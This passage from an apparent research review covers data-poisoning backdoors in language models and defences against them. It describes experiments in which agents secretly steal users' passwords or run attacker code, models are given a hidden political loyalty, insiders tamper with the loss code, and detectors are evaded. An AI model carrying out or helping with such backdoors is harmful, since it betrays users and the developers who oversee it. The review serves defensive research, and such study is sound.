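Average performance doesn't reveal the poisoning either. Benchmarks don't contain the trigger, and the poison is too rare to noticeably change the training loss. In the largest experiment described below, 420,000 of 260 billion tokens came from poisoned documents. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were ten units higher than on an ordinary one, the average loss would rise by only 0.000016.

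### The experiments with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran each combination three times.

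The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger, a crude hidden behaviour that can be measured without fine-tuning the model first. The researchers used perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

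With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so a share more than 20 times smaller had a similar effect. Models of all sizes also acquired the backdoor at a similar point in training, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

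Souly and colleagues then tried to implant a less destructive behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion weights from a checkpoint halfway through its run. Across poisoned shares from 0.1 to 5 percent, success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because the attack requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed.

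Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse dangerous requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors survive the fine-tuning and safety training that follow pretraining, and whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. Their largest run was also much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Their 13-billion-weight model was trained on one poisoned document per billion tokens. In a run with 30 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 120 billion tokens apart on average, and the effect of one might fade before the model reached the next. But larger models generally learn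 more from each example, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

### Replications and more harmful behaviour

Later experiments confirm that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but the number needed varies a lot. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, fine-tuned models with 1 and 8 billion weights to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present. About 50 poisoned examples were enough, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. The answer in each poisoned example was a single word of agreement, so the training data contained no harmful answers. The Llama models followed that word with harmful answers, whereas GPT-3.5 usually stopped after it.

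In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed more examples to plant a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned agents, models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, to do the requested work but also send the user's passwords and keys to an attacker without mentioning it in the reply. In 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same loss, but the backdoor worked between 23 and 99.7 percent of the time.

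In these runs, agents trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones often misbehaved even without the trigger, which made the attack easy to notice. Among the models with a working backdoor, 36 were trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of those behaved normally on at least 98 percent of ordinary requests. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 met that mark.

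Both studies poisoned fine-tuning data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poison in pretraining data from the open web could survive later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

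With 0.1 percent of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor survived. In the largest model, it worked on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path. It worked on 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure is reasonable for an agent with many users, but the rate per attempt is lower. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on benchmarks. The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and emerged only once fine-tuning had taught the model the conversation format, so a test of the pretrained model could easily have missed it.

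However, 0.1 percent of this dataset was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the final agent ran the program on only 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure is very uncertain, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model at that level, and another with 20 times as much poison ran the program slightly less often. The result shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive in a finished agent, but not that 250 documents can produce a dependable one.

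They also found that larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 and then 92.7 percent in larger ones. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were less vulnerable after fine-tuning. Their poison made models favour one company over a competitor. In a model with 65 million weights, it shifted this preference by 18.6 percentage points after pretraining, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the shift fell from 19.0 points to 2.6. A likely reason for the disagreement is that a general preference affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly, while a backdoor affects answers to a trigger that never appears in the clean data. The two groups also used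 different models and fine-tuning data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

### Poison that doesn't contain the hidden behaviour

In most of these attacks, the poisoned text shows or describes the behavior the attacker wants, so a filter can look for it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data.

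They computed the gradient that training on the secret prompt and response would produce, then searched for other texts whose gradients pointed in nearly the same direction. Training on those texts moves the weights much as training on the secret pair would. The conversion of gradient attacks into poisoned data, described earlier, uses the same idea.

Poisoning less than 0.005 percent of the tokens was enough to teach the secret response to models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and benchmark results hardly changed. To test whether a model had learned it, Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether each token of the response was among the model's 20 most likely continuations. Each token had about a 0.04 percent chance of passing this test by luck. For the largest model, the probability of getting the combined result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

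The purpose was benign, since a dataset's owner could use such a secret to prove that a company had trained on the data. As an attack, the method is limited because the poisoner must know the model's architecture and its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, and because the models learned only short random sequences. Searching over tokens also tends to produce unnatural text, which an ordinary quality filter might remove.

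A developer who suspects part of the training data could train a small model on that part alone and see what it learns. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) showed that poisoned data can pass this test. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to prompts with a trigger. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists without the trigger to the training data, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4 percent of the time.

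The simple model from the start of this section shows how this can happen. If every example has both the task and the trigger, training only determines that their contributions must add up to 1:

| Training data | Contribution of the task | Contribution of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Poisoned and clean examples | 0 | 1 |

The numbers in the first row are based on the assumptions that the task is three times as strong a signal as the trigger and that training favors small weights. The task then gets most of the credit, and the trigger has little effect when it appears in an unrelated question. Clean examples of the same task, without the German, rule out the task as the cause, so all the credit moves to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues propose a regression model of this kind as a possible explanation.

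The effect also appeared in experiments that did not involve hidden signals in numbers. A small image classifier put 9.8 percent of marked test images in the attacker's class after training on the poisoned set, and 60.5 percent after the researchers added clean images of the same digits. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tests, clean data raised the share of broadly harmful answers from 6.7 to 15.7 percent when the trigger was present. The clean data had to resemble the poison closely to have much effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

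Screening documents one by one also has limits. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

### What outsiders and insiders can do

Most of what an outsider publishes never reaches a model. Graf and colleagues estimated how much would, using public comments on other people's websites. They didn't post anything on real sites. Instead, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the openly published filters of a large dataset. Three conditions have to hold: the page must have comments (3.4 percent of pages), the comment must survive the conversion to plain text (71.9 percent), and the page must pass the filters (5.5 percent). Together,

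0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013

so about one attempt in 750 would succeed. To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

Poisoning training data through website comments may be harder than that. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only about 3 percent as much text. Many websites also block automated posts, and commercial developers may filter their data more strictly. Some developers rewrite web text with a language model before training, which removes gibberish poison, but about two thirds of the false claims tested survived.

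An insider avoids most of these obstacles. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, an agenda from the research organisation Forethought, covers attackers who can insert data at any point in training, test it against the developer's own filters and audits, and examine the model's weights during training.

| | Outsider | Insider with access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Poison that reaches training | about 0.13% of attempts, in the simulation with comments | potentially all of it |
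| Knowledge of the filters | published tools and guesswork | can test examples against the real filters |
| Timing | unknown | any stage, including the end |
| Knowledge of the model | often little | architecture, tokeniser and possibly weights |

Timing matters because clean training can weaken a backdoor, and less of it follows poison placed near the end of the run. The fine-tuning datasets used at that point are also much smaller and mostly private, so 50 or 1,000 examples there could have an effect that might take hundreds of thousands of web pages in pretraining. The method from *Winter Soldier* requires knowledge of the architecture and tokeniser. Unlike an anonymous commenter, the insider runs the risk that the company's records will connect the data to a particular account.

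### Can poisoning instil a secret loyalty?

A secret loyalty is harder to teach than a simple backdoor because the model has to work out for itself what would help its principal. Lamerton and Roger tested an intermediate case. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to encourage users towards extreme acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. They used other conversations to train the models to refuse when the user lacked such views or when a different politician would benefit.

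All three models showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the conditions. They showed it in at most 2.5 percent of those where the user's views didn't fit, and in at most 1 percent of those about other politicians. In further runs with the 7-billion-weight model, Lamerton and Roger diluted the poison with ordinary conversations. They also had another language model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for signs of poisoning, on a scale from 1 to 5:

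| Poisoned share of the data | Loyal behaviour when the conditions were met | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 |

The differences in loyal behaviour could be due to chance, so dilution did little to protect the model. But every run trained the model on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. The result supports the view that the poisoned share of the data matters little, and doesn't suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples would be enough.

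Lamerton and Roger consider the monitoring successful because a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. This is plausible at these shares of poisoned data, but with much rarer poison, false alarms become the main problem. The monitor gave its highest rating to two clean conversations in each sample of 100. At that rate, a million conversations would produce about 20,000 false alarms. If 250 of the million were poisoned and the monitor caught 40 percent of them, roughly its rate here, investigators would have to pick out 100 real cases from among the false alarms. The samples are tiny, so these numbers are rough.

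Audits of the finished models did worse. Lamerton and Roger questioned the models directly, gave them the beginnings of incriminating answers to complete, and used an automated auditing agent. Auditors who didn't know the principal found nothing that distinguished the loyal models from normal ones, even when they knew which kind of user activated the loyalty. When they did know the principal, their best technique exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts on the original models and 3 percent on the diluted ones. Methods that examine a model's internal computations might work better, but the experiment didn't include them.

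The main reason to doubt that poisoning can instil a broader loyalty today is the amount of data it would probably take. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, using the same model and method. It worked every time after 896 examples, whereas the narrow loyalty took a training set of about 60,000 conversations, including the ones that taught the model when to refuse. The other experiments suggest a similar trend:

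| Hidden behaviour | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to dangerous requests (Tan and colleagues) | fine-tuning | about 50 | success levels off |
| Gibberish (Souly and colleagues) | pretraining | 250 | works at all sizes tested |
| Fixed sentence (Lamerton and Roger) | fine-tuning | 896 | 100% |
| Stealing passwords and keys (Pallakonda and colleagues) | fine-tuning | about 1,000 | often works |
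| Narrow loyalty (Lamerton and Roger) | fine-tuning | about 60,000, with counterexamples | about 70% |

The models and definitions of success differ, and nobody tried to find the smallest dataset that would produce the loyalty, so the true gap may be smaller. The essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* still gives a reason to expect a gap. A generally loyal model has to know who its principal is and what that person wants, recognise opportunities to help, and judge the risk of discovery. Teaching all this probably takes many examples, and each one gives a filter another chance to find the poison.

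The essay also describes contrary evidence. In an experiment called Phantom Transfer, Draganov and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love the United Kingdom, had it answer ordinary questions, and removed every open reference to the country from the answers. Other companies' models still became pro-British when trained on those answers, even after screening by a language model that had been told exactly how the attack worked. If the same method could instil a secret loyalty, an attacker could use a great deal of poisoned data without a filter detecting it. So far it has produced only a favourable attitude, which is much simpler than a plan to serve someone secretly.

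The trained loyalty also did not always carry over to new situations. When the automated auditor knew the principal and the conditions and tried to recreate them, the three original models showed the loyalty in only 40 to 50 percent of audits. The diluted models showed it in 3 of 300 audits across all levels of auditor knowledge. Lamerton and Roger think that an attacker with more resources and better data could close this gap.

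Forethought expects poisoning to become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. According to the agenda, audits that only question a model could probably catch a secret loyalty today. That fits poorly with the failed audits in Lamerton and Roger, unless the agenda is referring to loyalties that are always active, which would give auditors more chances to notice them.

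*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) found no public case up to 5 August 2026 in which someone planted a dormant instruction in a population of AI agents and later activated it to cause widespread damage. This is only weakly reassuring, because a successful secret loyalty would be hard to find.

The experiments suggest that an insider who can add tens of thousands of conversations to the fine-tuning data could realistically instill a narrow loyalty. This is much less realistic for an outsider. Nobody in these studies instilled even a narrow loyalty through pretraining data, and the simpler backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested almost disappeared when they reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500.

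## Training methods that limit the effect of poisoned data

A developer may never find the poisoned examples in a training set, but some training methods limit the effect a few of them can have. A certified defence is a training method with a proof that up to a stated number of poisoned examples cannot change a given output. The proof holds however well the attacker disguises the examples. Researchers developed these methods for small image classifiers and have only recently begun to adapt them to language models.

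### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, trained many models on separate parts of the data and let them vote:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on the example itself, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, they added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
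2. Train a separate model on each part, with a fixed data order and random seed, so that the same part always produces the same model.
3. Show each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

An attacker who adds one example changes only one part of the training data. The proof makes the worst-case assumption that this example gives the attacker full control over the vote of the model trained on that part.

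Suppose 100 models classify a picture, and 70 vote for "cat" and 30 for "dog". Every model that the attacker turns from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two votes, so a tie requires 20 of them:

70 − 20 = 30 + 20 = 50

The attacker therefore has to poison at least 20 parts. In general, the number of poisoned examples that cannot change the answer is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

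A fixed order of the classes decides ties. If that order favours "dog", 20 poisoned examples are enough to change the answer, so the certificate covers only 19. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another.

The developer can calculate the certificate even if the dataset is already poisoned. As long as the number of poisoned examples is within the certificate's limit, the certificate guarantees that training without them would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, since models trained on clean data also make mistakes. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), certificates also cover inputs that contain a backdoor trigger, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained on clean data.

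The drawback is that each model learns from very little data:

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Poisoned images tolerated* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

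*The largest number at which half the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

Even a unanimous vote of k models tolerates only about k/2 poisoned examples, so large certificates require splitting the data into many parts, which leaves less data to train each model. On an easy task such as MNIST, a model can learn something useful from 50 images. On CIFAR-10, however, increasing the number of parts from 50 to 250 made the models so weak that both accuracy and the certificate fell.

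### Overlapping parts and the lethal dose

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) obtained somewhat larger certificates by training several models on each example. Its method, Finite Aggregation, divides the data into k × d small pieces, copies each piece into d of k × d overlapping training sets, and trains a model on each set. Each model still learns from 1/k of the data on average, but each poisoned example can affect d models.

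Each poisoned example reaches d models, but some of them would have voted for the attacker's answer anyway, so poisoning those gains the attacker nothing. Suppose k = 100 and d = 10, which gives 1,000 models, and 700 vote "cat" while 300 vote "dog", the attacker's answer. If each example reaches seven "cat" models and three "dog" models, poisoning it narrows the gap of 400 by only 14 votes. The attacker then needs 29 examples to close the gap, compared with 20 if every model reached had voted "cat". Real votes are less evenly spread, and the proof assumes that the attacker picks the most damaging pieces. On three image datasets, the share of test images with a certificate rose by at most 3 to 5 percentage points, and the developer had to train d times as many models.

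There may be little room for further improvement. The same three researchers argued for a general limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). If the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, they conjecture, no defence can tolerate more than roughly

N / n

poisoned examples in a training set of N. With that many, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average, so even the smallest sample from which anyone could learn the task is likely to be contaminated. They proved this for several simplified tasks, but not in general.

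One of these tasks is memorising unrelated facts, which language models also have to do. If a fact appears in one document in ten million, a model has to train on about ten million documents to come across it. If the conjecture is right, a dataset of a billion documents could then tolerate only about 100 poisoned ones aimed at that fact.

If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and improving it requires models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues achieved this by also training on altered copies of the images. This doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on a dataset of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

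### Why pretraining is a bad fit

The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted needed 250 poisoned documents. In the worst case, each document would fall in a different part of the training data and corrupt the model trained on that part. Even if all the models would otherwise agree, there would have to be at least 501 for the unpoisoned models to outvote the poisoned ones.

Dividing the 30 trillion tokens of Microsoft's run into 501 parts would leave about 60 billion tokens per model. At 20 tokens per weight, the usual ratio in the experiments with 250 documents, that is enough for a model with 3 billion weights, while Microsoft's has about a trillion. Training need not take more computation in total, since each token would still go to only one model. But the developer would have 501 weak models and need to run all of them to produce each answer. Protecting against an attacker with 1,000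 documents would require 2,001 models.

Language models also produce text rather than labels. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives two reasons why the voting proof doesn't apply directly to text. A certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed, so an attacker who can change the third token invalidates it. If the models vote on whole answers instead, hardly any two will write the same one, so no answer gets a clear majority.

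Their solution is to have the models vote on each token before any of them continues to the next. They also distinguish between changing an answer and making it harmful. Suppose 50 models choose "You" as the next token, 40 choose "To" and 10 choose "Mix". An attacker needs to switch only five votes to bring "To" level with "You", and that change may be harmless. To make "Mix" win, the attacker has to switch 17 votes from "You" and 7 from "To", which leaves 33 for "You", 33 for "To" and 34 for "Mix". The certificate therefore guarantees that up to 23 poisoned examples cannot make the models choose "Mix", although five can change the wording.

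Ghitu and Wicker tested this on two tasks:

| | Choosing the right software tool | Learning from human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per model | 1 billion | 1 to 4 billion |
| Number of models | 500 | 20 |
| Training examples per model | 100 | a twentieth of the dataset |
| Certificate against harmful changes | 249 poisoned examples for the median request | 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example, 8 to 9 with nine |

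In the tool task, the vote was correct 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on a single GPU instead of 0.3, though using enough GPUs in parallel could remove the delay. In the preference task, the certificate against any change at all was much shorter, covering about six tokens with one poisoned example and less than one with nine.

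A certificate of 249 is almost as large as the 250-document attack, but it covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model would be in all of them. Splitting fine-tuning data is still a promising use of the method, because these datasets are small and an insider can do a lot of damage with them. Voting also weakened attacks well beyond what the proof covers. With 10 percent of the preference data poisoned, an attack that made models mention a chosen company or person succeeded up to 49 percent of the time on a single model, but less than 6 percent of the time with 20 models voting.

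### Limits on poison in a single model

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for many models by tracking the lowest and highest values each weight could have if an attacker had changed up to n training examples. If every model within these ranges gives the same answer, that answer is certified. The method usually adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training.

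However, the ranges grow quickly. If every example's gradient lies between −1 and 1, one poisoned example in a batch of 100 can shift the average by up to 0.02. The calculation allows this shift for every weight at once, even though a single example may not be able to cause the largest shift in all of them. The resulting uncertainty about the weights then makes the next gradient uncertain too. Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches or few passes through the data to get useful guarantees. The ranges are especially loose for the type of loss that language models use. An exact calculation is possible for some simpler losses, but it requires a copy of the model's weights for every training step.

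A developer could also apply a robust averaging rule to the gradients of individual examples. Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved that for two of these rules, the geometric median and a clipped average, attackers can choose any final model they like once

number of weights ≥ 169 × (honest examples / poisoned examples)²

To see why, suppose training has reached the attackers' chosen model. This model fits the poisoned examples perfectly, so their gradients are zero and pull the geometric median towards zero. The honest gradients largely cancel, because random directions in a space with D dimensions are almost at right angles. If we cut each of the H honest gradients to length 1, their sum has a length of at most about 13 × H/√D. With the geometric median, training stops at the attackers' model if that length is less than the number of poisoned examples. Squaring this condition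 gives the formula.

With 1 percent poison, the threshold is 1.7 million weights, which is tiny for a language model. But Hoang proved the result only for linear and logistic regression, and for a model of that size the theorem also assumes about 150 billion honest examples. The theorem doesn't explain the attack with 250 documents, because at the poisoned share in the largest of those experiments, the formula would require about 66 trillion weights. It is a warning about attackers who control a sizeable share of the data. It also doesn't cover stronger rules such as RandEigen, which Lee and colleagues tried on individual examples.

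Hoang proposes training with fewer weights. In experiments on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, this reduced the attackers' opportunities but also limited what the model could learn, a tradeoff that few developers of large models would accept.

### Filtering and records of where data came from

Filters take far less compute than training hundreds of models, and they catch crude poison well. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) tested two filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". One looked for unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model to review the examples. Both found every poisoned example, and they wrongly flagged 0 and 6 percent of the clean ones, respectively.

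The same filters almost completely failed on the Phantom Transfer attack itself, which had made models pro-British. No filter removed more than 6 percent of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean data. GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56 percent of tests after a reviewer that knew exactly how the attack worked had filtered the data, compared with 50 percent after the researchers had removed examples at random. Having another model reword every answer reduced the rate to 44 percent. Five other defences did little better, although one, a classifier trained on examples of the actual poison, stopped one of four versions of the attack.

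This attack has a weakness that simple backdoors lack, because its strength depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The whole dataset was poisoned in the main tests, and half of it was poisoned in the version with a trigger. An outsider is unlikely to control that much of a company's fine-tuning data, but a supplier or an employee might.

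Scanning for triggers is also unreliable. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested several text scanners on prompts for models that handle both text and images. A gibberish scanner caught 70 percent of triggers that used look-alike characters, but every scanner missed nearly all triggers made of inserted words.

Deduplication, which removes near-identical documents, stops an attacker who posts the same text 250 times but not one who posts 250 different documents that share only a short phrase.

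A developer can keep provenance records without being able to recognise poisoned documents. The records list each document's source, collection date and a fingerprint of its content. If investigators later find one poisoned document, they can find and remove everything else from that source. The records could also strengthen the voting methods. If a developer assigned whole websites, rather than single documents, to parts of the training data, 250 poisoned pages on one site would reach only one model. An attacker could respond by spreading the pages over many sites, as comment spammers already do. Provenance records also don't show whether a reputable source has been tampered with. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters with records that auditors can check, and they consider both significantly underdeveloped.

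### Removing a backdoor by further training

Later training on clean data removes some backdoors completely. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites a backdoor triggered by news headlines from after the model's training period, which disappeared after fine-tuning on clean examples. Other backdoors survive, including the one that Ersoy and colleagues planted from a single pipeline stage. The developer usually can't tell which kind a model has, because testing whether a backdoor is gone requires knowing the trigger.

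In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can make things worse by teaching a model to hide its trigger better. A more specialised version disturbs the model's internal values instead of its inputs, so it can provoke the hidden behaviour without the right trigger. According to Matsuoka, this version removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, but it is not guaranteed to work.

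### Searching the finished model

Several recent methods look for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. A scanner from Microsoft, *Trigger in the Haystack*, gets a model to reveal poisoned examples that it has memorised and uses them to reconstruct the trigger. Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. A backdoor often responds to more than one trigger, which makes the search easier. In the models studied in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the intended trigger also set off the harmful behaviour.

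However, the scanner depends on memorisation. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their method instead fine-tunes a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and examines where they differ most.

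One test model, with 7 billion weights, produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference between the two models was about 204 standard deviations above normal. It was only 7 for a backdoor that required the user both to claim to work for the federal government and to ask for a position on policy. Prompts that met only some of these conditions scored nearly 4. A narrow secret loyalty would probably resemble this second, harder case. The test was also somewhat easier than a real audit, because the researchers had added a few groups of prompts related to the triggers. A real auditor would depend on a large collection of ordinary prompts happening to contain something similar.

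Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger in the weights alone, without running the model. Other detectors monitor a model while people use it. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common speedup for language models, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. When a trigger is present, the two models agree less often. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that checks for unusual changes from layer to layer.

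Researchers have tested all four methods against attackers who know how they work:

| Method | Ordinary backdoors | Attacker who knows the method |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the trigger from the weights | found a trigger word in 14 of 14 | found it in 0 of 16, with no loss to the attacker |
| Comparison with a trusted copy | strong signal for most backdoors | signal remains unless the backdoor weakens |
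| Agreement with a draft model | 0.92 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect* | close to chance, but the backdoor works at most 23% of the time |
| Changes from layer to layer | 100% of triggered prompts | up to 16.5% get through |

*Measured against an attacker who made only a weak attempt to hide.

Khilar's attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method scans and filled those layers with noise. The other three methods are harder to evade because they measure the change in behaviour itself, or something close to it, and an attacker who suppresses that change also suppresses the backdoor.

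Detectors that screen prompts while a model is in use also have to process enormous numbers of harmless ones. *LoRAScan* (2026) rejected 98.5 percent of triggered prompts in models with small add-on adapters, compared with 72 percent for an older filter called ONION. LoRAScan also rejected 3.4 percent of clean prompts, or 34,000 per million. A company could not refuse that many ordinary requests, but it could send them to a second check.

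To evade these detectors, the attackers had to change how the model was trained, by freezing chosen layers or adding a penalty to the loss. An outsider who can only publish web pages can't make these changes, so the detectors' results against outsiders should be closer to their results on ordinary backdoors. Employees with access to the training code could use either method, and in theory could also plant some backdoors that no efficient test will find.

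## Insiders who change code, settings or records

An employee, or an AI agent with an employee's permissions, can tamper with a whole run through its shared code and settings, without controlling any of the machines or adding bad documents to the dataset. The right defences depend on whether the insider secretly departs from the training specification or gets a harmful change approved as part of it.

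### Departures and malicious specifications

In a departure, the run does something other than what the company declared. For example, someone replaces a data file after the team has settled on the dataset, or edits a checkpoint. The specification is still sound, so anyone who repeats the affected steps from it will get weights that differ from those on record.

A malicious specification includes the attack in the training run the company declares. Because the actual run matches the declaration exactly, an auditor who repeats it will reproduce the harmful model and find no discrepancy.

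Most types of tampering can take either form:

| Target | Departure | Malicious specification |
|---|---|---|
| Data | swapping a file after approval | getting a poisoned source approved as part of the data mixture |
| Loss or reward | changing the code on the machines only | merging the change into the official code |
| Data order | supplying batches in a different order from the declared one | declaring a harmful order |
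| Weights | editing a checkpoint during the run | starting from weights that already contain a backdoor |

Repeating parts of a run can expose everything in the middle column but nothing in the right-hand column. To stop a malicious specification, someone has to either understand the change before approving it or find its effects in the finished model.

The boundary also depends on how much the specification covers. If it names the dataset but not the order of the examples, an insider can choose a harmful order without violating it. The same goes for random seeds, software libraries and compilers. An insider who can rewrite the specification after the run can make a departure look like compliance, so the company has to lock the specification before the run starts.

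### A few lines in the loss code

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss. During training, their code made altered copies of some examples in memory and added the model's loss on these copies to its ordinary loss. The attacker never saw the training data, the run or the finished model.

| Ordinary task | Hidden behaviour | Accuracy on the ordinary task, without → with the attack | Success of the hidden behaviour, without → with the attack |
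|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | labels any image with a small pattern "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Judging film reviews | rates any review that mentions a chosen name as positive | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |
| Counting faces | identifies particular people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |

The stored dataset stays clean, so data filters and provenance records do not reveal the attack. The attacker can also add a third term to the loss to train the model to pass known backdoor detectors.

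A careful reader of the code could find the change, but automated tests probably wouldn't. In three popular code collections that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined, the tests checked only that the loss had the right shape, not that its value was correct. The attack also takes extra time and memory. Limiting it to a tenth of the batches reduces this overhead, and engineers can notice what remains only if they know how long training should take. Developers of large models are more likely than most to notice, since they track the speed of their runs closely.

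### Changing only the order of the data

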